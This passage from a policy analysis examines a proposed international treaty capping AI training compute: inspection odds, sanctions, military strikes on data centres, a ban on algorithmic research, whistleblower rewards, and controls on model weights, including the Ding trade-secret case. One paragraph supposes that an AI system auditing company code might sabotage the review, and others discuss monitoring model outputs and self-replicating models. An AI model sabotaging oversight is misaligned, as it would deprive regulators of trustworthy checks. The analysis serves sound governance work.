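| 200 | 10% | $180 billion |
| 2,000 | 1% | $1.98 trillion |

Good intelligence would shorten the list, and a site that escapes detection one year faces another search the next. The voting rule is a more serious weakness, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. China could veto a visit to a site in China, and the United States could do the same at home. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

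### The goals of nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around numerical goals. Inspectors aim to notice if enough material to make one bomb goes missing, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to notice within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The last two have longer deadlines because a state needs more time to turn them into a weapon. The agency also sets a detection probability, 90 percent for the most sensitive material and as low as 20 percent for some other checks, which determines how many items inspectors measure.

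At 90 percent, a sanction of only $2.2 billion would deter the $20 billion violation, provided the state also lost its gain. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals as precedents, but their draft sets no target for detection probability. It does supply figures for the other two goals. The quantity is 10^24 FLOP, and the time depends on the size of the cluster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP |
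|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

A site with 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run between monthly visits and go back to serving customers the next day, so it would need continuous monitoring. A cluster of 100 chips would need a visit only about every three months, if inspectors knew where it was.

The analogy with nuclear material breaks down over time because the compute needed for a given capability may fall threefold a year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. If the amount of uranium needed fell at that rate, 25 kilograms would shrink to less than one kilogram in three years, and the agency would have to account for uranium ever more precisely.

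The agency also learned that monitoring declared sites is not enough. In the 1980s, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while inspectors visited its declared facilities, some of them in the same complex as the secret work. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

### How to punish a state

Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, and recommend force. Each of these would require consensus, so neither of the council's two founding members, China and the United States, could be punished without its own consent. No court can collect a fine from either country, so against each other they would have to rely on measures each could take alone.

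Trade sanctions are the usual first step. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 episodes from the twentieth century and judged that sanctions at least partly succeeded in a third of them. Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of their data and counted fewer than 5 percent of the cases as successes. Both figures may understate the deterrent effect, because they leave out threats that worked before sanctions were imposed. But most targets in those studies were much weaker than the countries sanctioning them, and a trade war between the two largest economies would hurt both.

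Cutting off chips would cost the countries that impose it less and would be more closely related to the offense. The draft presumes that members may buy AI chips and non-members may not. Losing access is a heavy sanction for a country without its own chip industry, and it gets heavier as the country's existing chips age. It would affect China less, because China makes some of its own chips, and would have little effect on the United States as long as Taiwan kept supplying it.

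The largest peaceful sanction may be the end of the treaty, because once one side cheats, the other can withdraw and start training too. If a state values the treaty at $10 billion a year and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, losing it costs $100 billion. Deterring the $20 billion violation then requires a 17 percent chance of detection. If the state expects the treaty to collapse in two years anyway, losing it costs only $17 billion, and the required chance rises to 54 percent. A treaty that looks temporary is therefore harder to enforce. Withdrawal is also useless if the violator has already gained a lead that its rival can't close.

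The draft treaty discourages withdrawal. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice, give up or disable its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment, and accept that other countries may still use force if it starts building superintelligence. The threat of sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or bombs to disable the violator's data centers. One model estimates how much this would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It projects each country's chips and algorithmic progress, removes some of the chips, and calculates how much later the country reaches a set level of effective compute. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of the existing chips causes little delay, because new ones soon replace them. Destroying the chip factories can cause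 nearly ten times as much delay, but only if it happens before the country has installed the chips it needs.

If an attacker hits both the chips and the factories, the delay shrinks more slowly as superintelligence approaches. The most effective campaign also destroys 90 percent of new chips every month. Even then, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, and the overall range is roughly one to five years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. China would find this harder than the United States would, because the United States has far more chips to destroy and China depends partly on the same factories.

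The target's government can also respond by seizing surviving chips and giving them to the leading developer. Seizing 90 percent of them nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories. After a lighter attack, that developer may end up with more compute than it had before.

The model assumes the target keeps building data centers at the planned rate. Under the treaty, an attack should cause a longer delay, because the council could limit chip production and everyone would know where the declared chips were. Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A country would be more likely to press a switch than to start a war, so a threat to use one is easier to believe. But each government would have to trust its rival, and anyone who might hack that rival, with the power to shut down its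 data centers.

Whether any of these sanctions is large enough to deter cheating depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government may accept almost any loss if it expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, but it has nothing to gain by cheating if it expects to lose control of the superintelligence. Peter Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also punish violators. That seems plausible for the leaders who first sign the treaty, but their successors may think differently.

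### Does enforcement have to keep growing?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI (not the Peter Barnett cited above), made the best-known case against a lasting cap in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). As better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people train a given model, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers in every country. He feared that this would lead to something close to a worldwide police state, and that it might be as hard to undo as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

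The draft's numbers support the first part of this argument. Suppose 16 H100s are the most anyone can safely leave unmonitored today. The table shows how long that limit takes to fall to one H100.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until the limit is one H100 |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 5.9 years |
| 3× | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 8 months |

If training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, as a cap at that level implies, governments have more time. The safe limit today would be 16,000 H100s, and if it fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single H100 in 8.8 years.

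Scher and colleagues accept this logic. They write that without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore propose to stop algorithms and chips from improving by restricting research on both. Enforcement then has to grow only as fast as those restrictions fail. This replaces surveillance of computers with surveillance of researchers, who are far fewer. Matthew Barnett could answer that this changes only the target of the surveillance, which must last just as long.

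Another reply is that the cap doesn't need to last forever. Five years of work on safety might reduce the risk substantially, though Scher and colleagues doubt it would be enough. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human that caps will become harder to maintain and may lose their relevance, but he still wants the extra time they would provide. A short cap avoids much of the surveillance that a long one would need, but states must agree on how it ends, and as the withdrawal example showed, they have less to lose by breaking a treaty that is about to expire.

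Scher and colleagues also argue that people would not be freer without a treaty. They expect that a few people at one company would then control superintelligence, if anyone can control it at all, and that this would concentrate power more than any inspectorate would. This reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is far away, the treaty imposes surveillance now to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

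### Which losses of control can governments reverse?

Even governments that don't want a cap today may want to be able to impose one later. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates how easily they could recover it.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| owners defeat the monitoring of chips | chips spread too widely to track | algorithms keep improving |
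| AI companies gain political influence | chip production spreads | new methods need much less compute, or models gain ability by running longer |
| states refuse inspections | training works across scattered sites | someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| leaders won't punish violations | research restrictions fail | someone releases such a model |
| | society comes to depend on AI | someone releases a model that can spread by itself |
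| | more countries become major AI powers, or war breaks out | |

The reversible losses are mostly political or technical. A new leader can agree to inspections that the last one refused, and engineers can repair a faulty monitoring device. But nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known, and a country that deletes a dangerous model can't easily prove that no copies remain.

Calling a lack of deterrence "reversible" may be too optimistic, because a government that ignores one proven violation will have trouble convincing anyone that it would punish the next.

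The losses also make one another worse. If chips spread beyond tracking, each improvement in algorithms lets more untracked clusters train a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. The draft leaves existing models alone on the assumption that they can't do much to advance AI research. METR's estimate that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful in late 2026. If the assumption is wrong, inspectors must monitor what models do as well as how people train them.

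Nobody can predict when any of these losses will become permanent, so Peter Barnett recommends cheap precautions now. Governments would record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would also encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them. Most of these measures would also help enforce export controls, so they would be useful even if no treaty follows.

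### The cost of a cap

Inspectors would be a small part of the expense. The survey cited earlier estimated that there are at most 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Placing 20 inspectors at each, at an assumed $150,000 per person, would cost about $4 billion a year. That is more than twenty times what the IAEA spends on nuclear inspections but less than 1 percent of what the world's AI chips cost. Smaller sites would add to the cost, though consolidation would reduce their number.

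Switching off the chips would cost far more. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and renting them all for a year at the $2 an hour used earlier would cost about $350 billion. This figure is rough, since owners don't rent out every chip for every hour, but a loss on this scale explains why Scher and colleagues want monitoring good enough to keep existing models running. If restrictions on networks and software wasted a tenth of the chips' capacity, the loss would still be $35 billion a year, almost nine times the cost of the inspectors.

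Punishing states by mistake would also be expensive. If a compliant state has a 5 percent chance of suffering the $60 billion sanction, it loses $3 billion on average. That makes compliance less attractive, so the detection probability needed to deter the $20 billion violation rises from 25 to 29 percent. An attack on a data center that was following the rules could start a war. Inspections may also expose military or commercial secrets.

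The draft allows exceptions to the cap for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But it would forbid any other new model that costs more than about a million dollars to train, including many that would be harmless and useful. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the chance at one in a million would think the treaty sacrificed a huge amount of medical and scientific progress for almost no gain in safety.

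## A proposed ban on research into better algorithms

The draft treaty that caps training compute would also ban some research into better algorithms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls limits on training runs "a solid start" but not enough on their own.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency as well as steady progress, because jumps give inspectors less time to lower their limits. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would let somebody with 16 H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, do the work of 115. Researchers could also find an approach outside deep learning that needs far fewer chips. Current models learn much less than people do from the same amount of data, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign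 that much more efficient methods exist.

### What counts as forbidden research

The draft treaty restricts work on general-purpose training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. It also restricts methods for training across scattered sites, designs for better AI chips, and better ways of making them. A division of the treaty's technical body decides which research countries must ban and which may continue under monitoring, and it can change these decisions later. Countries may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

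Another version of the treaty restricts much more research. It was published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Article VIII of this version covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. An engineer who made a frontier chatbot 5 percent cheaper to run would be doing restricted research under this version, but probably not under the other.

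*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that companies would exploit a vaguely defined ban, much as multinationals legally avoid most of their tax. It calls for thresholds as precise as those in weapons agreements, such as the one covering missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, it suggests testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself without help. But inspectors can run such tests only on a finished model, when the research behind it is already complete and other people may know the method.

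A numerical limit on research would be easy to get around. If a treaty banned any method that makes training more than 20 percent more efficient, ten legal methods that each added 10 percent would together make training 2.6 times as efficient. The gain from a method can also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the same method might be legal on a small cluster and illegal on a large one. And researchers often don't know how much an idea will improve efficiency until they try it.

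### How little compute an invention can take

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. Barnett listed the techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in their predecessors. For each technique, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

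The table gives four of the results. The last column assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into units | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm | keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
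| FlashAttention | speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days |

At $2 an hour per chip, anyone could rerun all the training in the Transformer paper for about $56.

About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. About half could also have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. The draft treaty lets people own 16 of these chips without declaring them, so inspectors monitoring declared sites would not have seen at least half of this research.

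Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so a short test is enough. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, used machines with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Among papers that used more than a negligible amount of compute, total operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold a year, while performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends in operations and hardware speed continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and, leaving out the negligible cases, 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow algorithmic progress. However, researchers may have used more compute because they had more, and a cap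 would give them a reason to use less.

The study counts only the experiments in papers that introduced a successful technique. It leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale, so finding these techniques took more compute than the study counts. It also covers only the pretraining of open models. Reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could need much more compute or much less.

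### Testing ideas at full size

A method that works on eight chips may not work on 10,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an interview with two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, as evidence that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests can also miss good ideas.

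AI companies spend heavily on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10 percent paid for the final training of released models. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of each company's spending paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models, but outsiders don't know how much went to each. A company behind the frontier could spend a larger share on final training because it can skip many experiments by copying what the leaders found to work. MiniMax's figure fits this explanation, but Z.ai's is barely higher than OpenAI's.

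A hidden team with a few chips can therefore have new ideas but will struggle to find out which ones matter. Suppose ten of its ideas look good in small tests and two of them would work at full size. A large company can test all ten at full size, but a team that can do only one large run, and picks two ideas for it at random, has a 1 in 45 chance of picking the right two. To do better, it needs thousands of chips, which inspectors are much more likely to find, or help from someone who already has them.

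### Ways to detect forbidden research

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organizations that have declared themselves, five target the use of monitored chips, and three aim to stop capable models and methods from spreading. The likely violators range from a secret government program or a well-known AI company to a few academics who reject the ban.

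Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. Agencies could look for chip rentals, unusual hiring and suspicious communications. AI research leaves fewer traces than a weapons program, because chips and data centers are its only conspicuous physical inputs and it may not need many of them. It does need skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If such people disappear from public view, that can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because physicists in the US had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

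Known companies could have resident auditors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. One auditor for every 25 of the 5,000 researchers would mean 200 auditors, costing about $30 million a year at $150,000 each. The auditors could see who was working on what and sit in on meetings, but they couldn't read all the code.

An AI system could check a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and show auditors only suspected violations, which would protect the company's secrets. If 5,000 researchers each make 1,000 changes to the code a year and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, the auditors would have 5,000 false alarms a year to look into, or about one per auditor every two weeks. That is manageable. It would be harder to make sure that the company submits all its code and that nobody can trick the AI system, which might also sabotage the review itself.

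Monitoring the work of AI models costs much more than employing auditors. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varied a lot with the type of work. Monitoring half of the world's AI chips that closely would cost about $35 billion a year in chip rental, at the rate of $2 per chip per hour used earlier. A narrower check for forbidden research might cost less.

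Scher also recommends that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and allow only known methods, or new ones that don't matter for frontier AI. This would work even if inspectors never found the people who invented a forbidden method. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training and has secretly found a method that saves 30 percent, worth $300 million a year. It gets those savings only if it can use the method in its large data centers. If inspectors review the code there, the company loses most of the gain, and a much smaller expected sanction is enough to deter the research. The check fails against a violator with a large hidden data center. A violator could also get past it by improving the training data, because inspectors may not be able to tell which data counts as a forbidden improvement.

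### How much research would stop

Most AI researchers want a legal job, and investors would avoid a field that governments had criminalized. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Scher has no data behind this figure, calls it speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

Still, the guess helps show how strict a ban would have to be. If progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would slow a threefold annual improvement in efficiency to about 12 percent a year. Cutting effort to one percent would slow it to 1 percent a year. At Scher's upper figure, the threat from already hidden chips would therefore stay about the same, since the chips would wear out about as fast as algorithms improved.

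The ban would slow progress less if the first researchers on a problem contribute more than those who join later. If progress depends on the square root of effort, for example, cutting effort to a tenth would cut the pace only to about a third. Efficiency would then improve by about 41 percent a year, or nearly sixfold over five years. Those who broke the law might also be unusually able or determined, which would speed progress further.

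### Whistleblowers

A secret project can fail because one participant reports it. If each of *n* participants independently has a chance *r* of doing so, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)^n, the same formula as for repeated inspections.

The table uses a 2 percent chance per person. It gives the sanction needed to deter a violation worth $100 million, assuming that every report leads to punishment and the violator keeps the gain.

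| Participants | Chance of at least one report | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | $102 million |
| 50 | 64% | $157 million |
| 20 | 33% | $300 million |
| 5 | 10% | $1.04 billion |
| 2 | 4% | $2.5 billion |

Large companies would find it hard to keep a forbidden project secret, while a handful of friends might manage it easily. Organizers of secret projects also choose members carefully, so the members' decisions about reporting are not really independent. Suppose that half of all 50-person projects are recruited so well that nobody would ever talk, and that each person in the other half has a 4 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 2 percent, but the chance that a project is reported is 44 percent, down from 64 percent if everyone had the same independent 2 percent chance.

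Rewards could make people more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays for information that leads to sanctions above $1 million. Awards total 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) puts fiscal 2025 awards at about $60 million for 48 people, an average of $1.25 million. The average has since fallen, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026).

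At the SEC's rates, a $300 million fine for a forbidden project would earn an informant $30 million to $90 million. If the prospect raised each person's chance of reporting from 2 to 10 percent, the chance of exposing a five-person project would rise from 10 to 41 percent. But a violator may be unable to pay the fine, and a secret government laboratory will not pay one, so public money would have to fund the reward in those cases. The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone in a state project.

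Agencies also need staff to sort through the reports. The SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the year it paid those 48 people, though the two figures don't give a success rate because many awards relate to older tips. An AI agency would get many false reports from rivals and angry former colleagues.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system called *fine-insured bounties*. Whoever proves a violation collects the fine, and everyone must carry insurance that covers it. If each member of a 50-person project faces a $1 million fine, the first to report the others collects $49 million from their insurers, compared with $4 million in a five-person project. The insurance covers violators who couldn't pay the fine themselves, and it gives insurers a reason to watch their clients.

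Violators could get around a simple version by having a friend report them and hand back the bounty, so the government would have to keep part of each fine. People might also plant evidence on their colleagues, since a conviction would make them rich. Innocent researchers would also have to pay premiums. If an insurer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a machine-learning researcher will owe a $10 million fine, it must charge at least $10,000 a year. For the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, premiums would total at least $700 million a year.

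### When AI systems do the research

These calculations all depend on the number of people who could report a violation. If AI agents take over most of the work, a project that once needed 50 researchers may need only five. The chance that one of them reports it would then fall from 64 to 10 percent, and the sanction needed to deter a $100 million violation would rise from $157 million to over $1 billion. METR estimates that AI already accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this change has begun.

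Scher notes that a violator needs both experts and compute until AI research is automated, after which compute alone may be enough. Governments would then lose interviews, employment records and most whistleblowers as sources of evidence. They also couldn't detect a secret project by noticing that researchers had left their universities, because AI agents could do the work instead. The violator could run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow.

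Monitoring AI systems is easier to justify, though, because they have no private lives to protect. On declared chips, software could read what a model writes and flag forbidden research. Inspectors could also limit those chips to running approved models. Scher points out that the closest precedent, the locks meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. None of these checks would work on undeclared chips, and a small research model may run on an ordinary computer.

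Governments could try to prevent such models from existing. Scher suggests, as an example, a rule that would limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But no current test can prove that a model lacks an ability, and the rule would not affect models that companies have already trained.

### Severe penalties and lawful research

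If violations are rarely detected, penalties must be heavy to deter them. If the authorities catch one in ten small teams, a researcher who would gain $2 million from forbidden work must expect to lose the equivalent of $20 million if caught to be deterred. Few people have that much, so the law would have to threaten prison. Under the draft treaty, each country would set its own penalties, which should be proportionate and strong enough to deter violations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence, at humanity's expense, as a crime against humanity.

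Nagin's evidence gives little reason to expect that very long prison sentences would make up for rare detection. They could also remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser offence rather than a more serious one, if a minor improvement to a training method carried the same 20-year term as a superintelligence project.

Heavy penalties for breaking a vague rule also drive people out of legal work, just as wrongful fines drive out lawful companies. If designing software to read medical scans is worth $200,000 more to a researcher than the next best job, and the punishment is as bad as losing $20 million, the researcher will give up the work when the risk of being wrongly punished is above 1 percent. If the penalty doubles, a risk above half a percent is enough. The researcher also ignores most of the benefit to patients, so society may lose far more than $200,000. Richard Craswell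 and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Very high penalties make excessive caution more likely.

Governments could reduce this problem by requiring researchers in sensitive fields to register their plans and get an answer before starting. Someone who followed an approved plan would not be punished, even if the approval turned out to be a mistake, and the heaviest penalties would apply only to people who hid their work. Scher favors registration partly because it removes excuses. Approval takes months in some other fields, but software could handle the simple cases quickly.

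Paying researchers to do other work would also help. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion, less than the $4 billion that the treaty's data-center inspectors might cost. The salaries would make forbidden work less attractive and give researchers something to lose. A researcher without the savings to pay a $5 million fine may still be unwilling to risk losing ten years of pay worth the same amount.

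For a government, the equivalent could be access to chips. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States let China buy chips on equal terms if China bans recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research in which models build better successors. The US could threaten to end the sales if China cheated, but it would have to detect the cheating first, and the chips already delivered would keep working.

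### Nuclear secrecy and freedom of research

The closest legal precedent for a research ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret."

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding results in 1940, before governments required it. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity, so keeping the result secret may have set back the German weapons program.

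However, the difficulty of making bomb material also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant, yet nine countries now have nuclear weapons. By contrast, someone who invents a better training method may already have the chips needed to use it. The US also classified most of its bomb research from the beginning, whereas AI researchers have published theirs for decades.

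American courts have never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before it occurs. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Judges might see such a danger in instructions for building a working superintelligence, but are unlikely to see it in a paper that cuts the cost of training by 3 percent.

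Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for a ban. Until 1996 the US government treated much encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the export licensing rules violated his freedom of speech, and a federal court agreed. Later rulings left the law unsettled. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights, so the US government could more easily restrict the release of a model than the publication of an algorithm.

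The argument for free inquiry applies regardless of American law, because researchers can't know in advance which ideas will matter and outsiders find many of the mistakes in published work. A ban could also hinder safety research, because understanding how a model learns may show how to train it more efficiently. Scher and colleagues reply that a ban could be narrow, with negligible effects outside AI, though they concede that it might have to be fairly broad within the field. In the two versions of Article VIII, a difference of a few words is enough to turn a narrow ban into one that covers nearly every efficiency improvement.

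Another objection concerns privacy. *Article IX* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted topics, including those who had left the field. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions only employment. Both allow interviews, which American and Chinese officials would conduct under the Scher draft. A government could use these powers to harass dissidents who were computer scientists, or to steal a rival country's commercial secrets.

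Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of the 28 measures for political repression. Whistleblower channels intrude on few people, automated reviews can keep most information from human inspectors, and a researcher's home country could oversee interviews by foreign officials. These safeguards would help where courts are independent, but without independent courts, the same government would run the surveillance and decide whether anyone had abused it.

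Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers is a reasonable estimate of how many people the surveillance would have to cover, though nobody knows the exact number. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. If AI assistants let many of those people do frontier research, the government would also have to watch them to keep the ban effective.

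## Controls on model weights

A research ban aims to stop people from learning how to build a dangerous model. If somebody builds one anyway, anyone who obtains its weights has the model's abilities without doing the research or training. The authorities then have to control a file, which is harder than controlling the chips that produced it.

### Copying, running and deleting a model

Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. They fit on a drive the size of a phone, and a connection of 1 gigabit per second can send them abroad in 2.2 hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original. A company may never notice the theft because, unlike with a stolen chip, it still has the weights.

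A few chips are enough to run a model that took 10,000 or more to train, as long as they have enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so thirteen of them can hold 1 TB. The draft treaty on training compute would let anyone keep 16 without declaring them, which is enough to run the largest open models without inspectors knowing. But a cluster that small can serve only a limited number of users at once, and running thousands of copies in parallel still takes a data center that inspectors might find.

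Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been destroyed. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because developers spread a model over many chips and regularly save its state. Suppose investigators know of 50 copies and are 99 percent sure that the owner destroyed each one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are gone is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, not counting any copies they don't know about. Barnett adds that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

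### American export controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the worldwide licensing system that the government later scrapped, was also the first American attempt to license the export of weights. It covered *closed* models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to most countries would have required a license, though companies based in the US or a close ally could still have used them in many of their own foreign data centers. The rule exempted published weights, along with any closed model less capable than the best open one.

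That second exemption made sense, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant the rule would have protected each closed model only until open models caught up. If that takes eight months, a thief who steals the weights after six months gets them only two months before an equally capable open model is available.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies had not yet had to comply, so the rule was never tested in practice. It would probably have constrained law-abiding companies, which sign contracts and keep logs when they move a model to a data center abroad, but done little to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

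The Commerce Department tried a more direct method in June 2026. In a letter of June 12, it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched off its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everybody that night (Kahn, 2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

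The order took effect within hours because a single company controlled the models and had a lot to lose by refusing. The chance of detecting a violation was close to 100 percent. But the order also cut off every American customer, even though it did not cover them. A similar letter would have achieved nothing if the weights had already been on the internet.

### The theft of Google's secrets

No American court has yet sentenced anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and took files about its AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. An insider stealing weights would do much the same thing.

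Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that planned to train large models. A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after the first upload.

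In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and each theft count up to 10 years and $250,000. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that tying Ding to Chinese companies, as prosecutors had done, did not prove this.

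On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing in part that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Someone who stole model weights could make the same argument, since the victim keeps the original.

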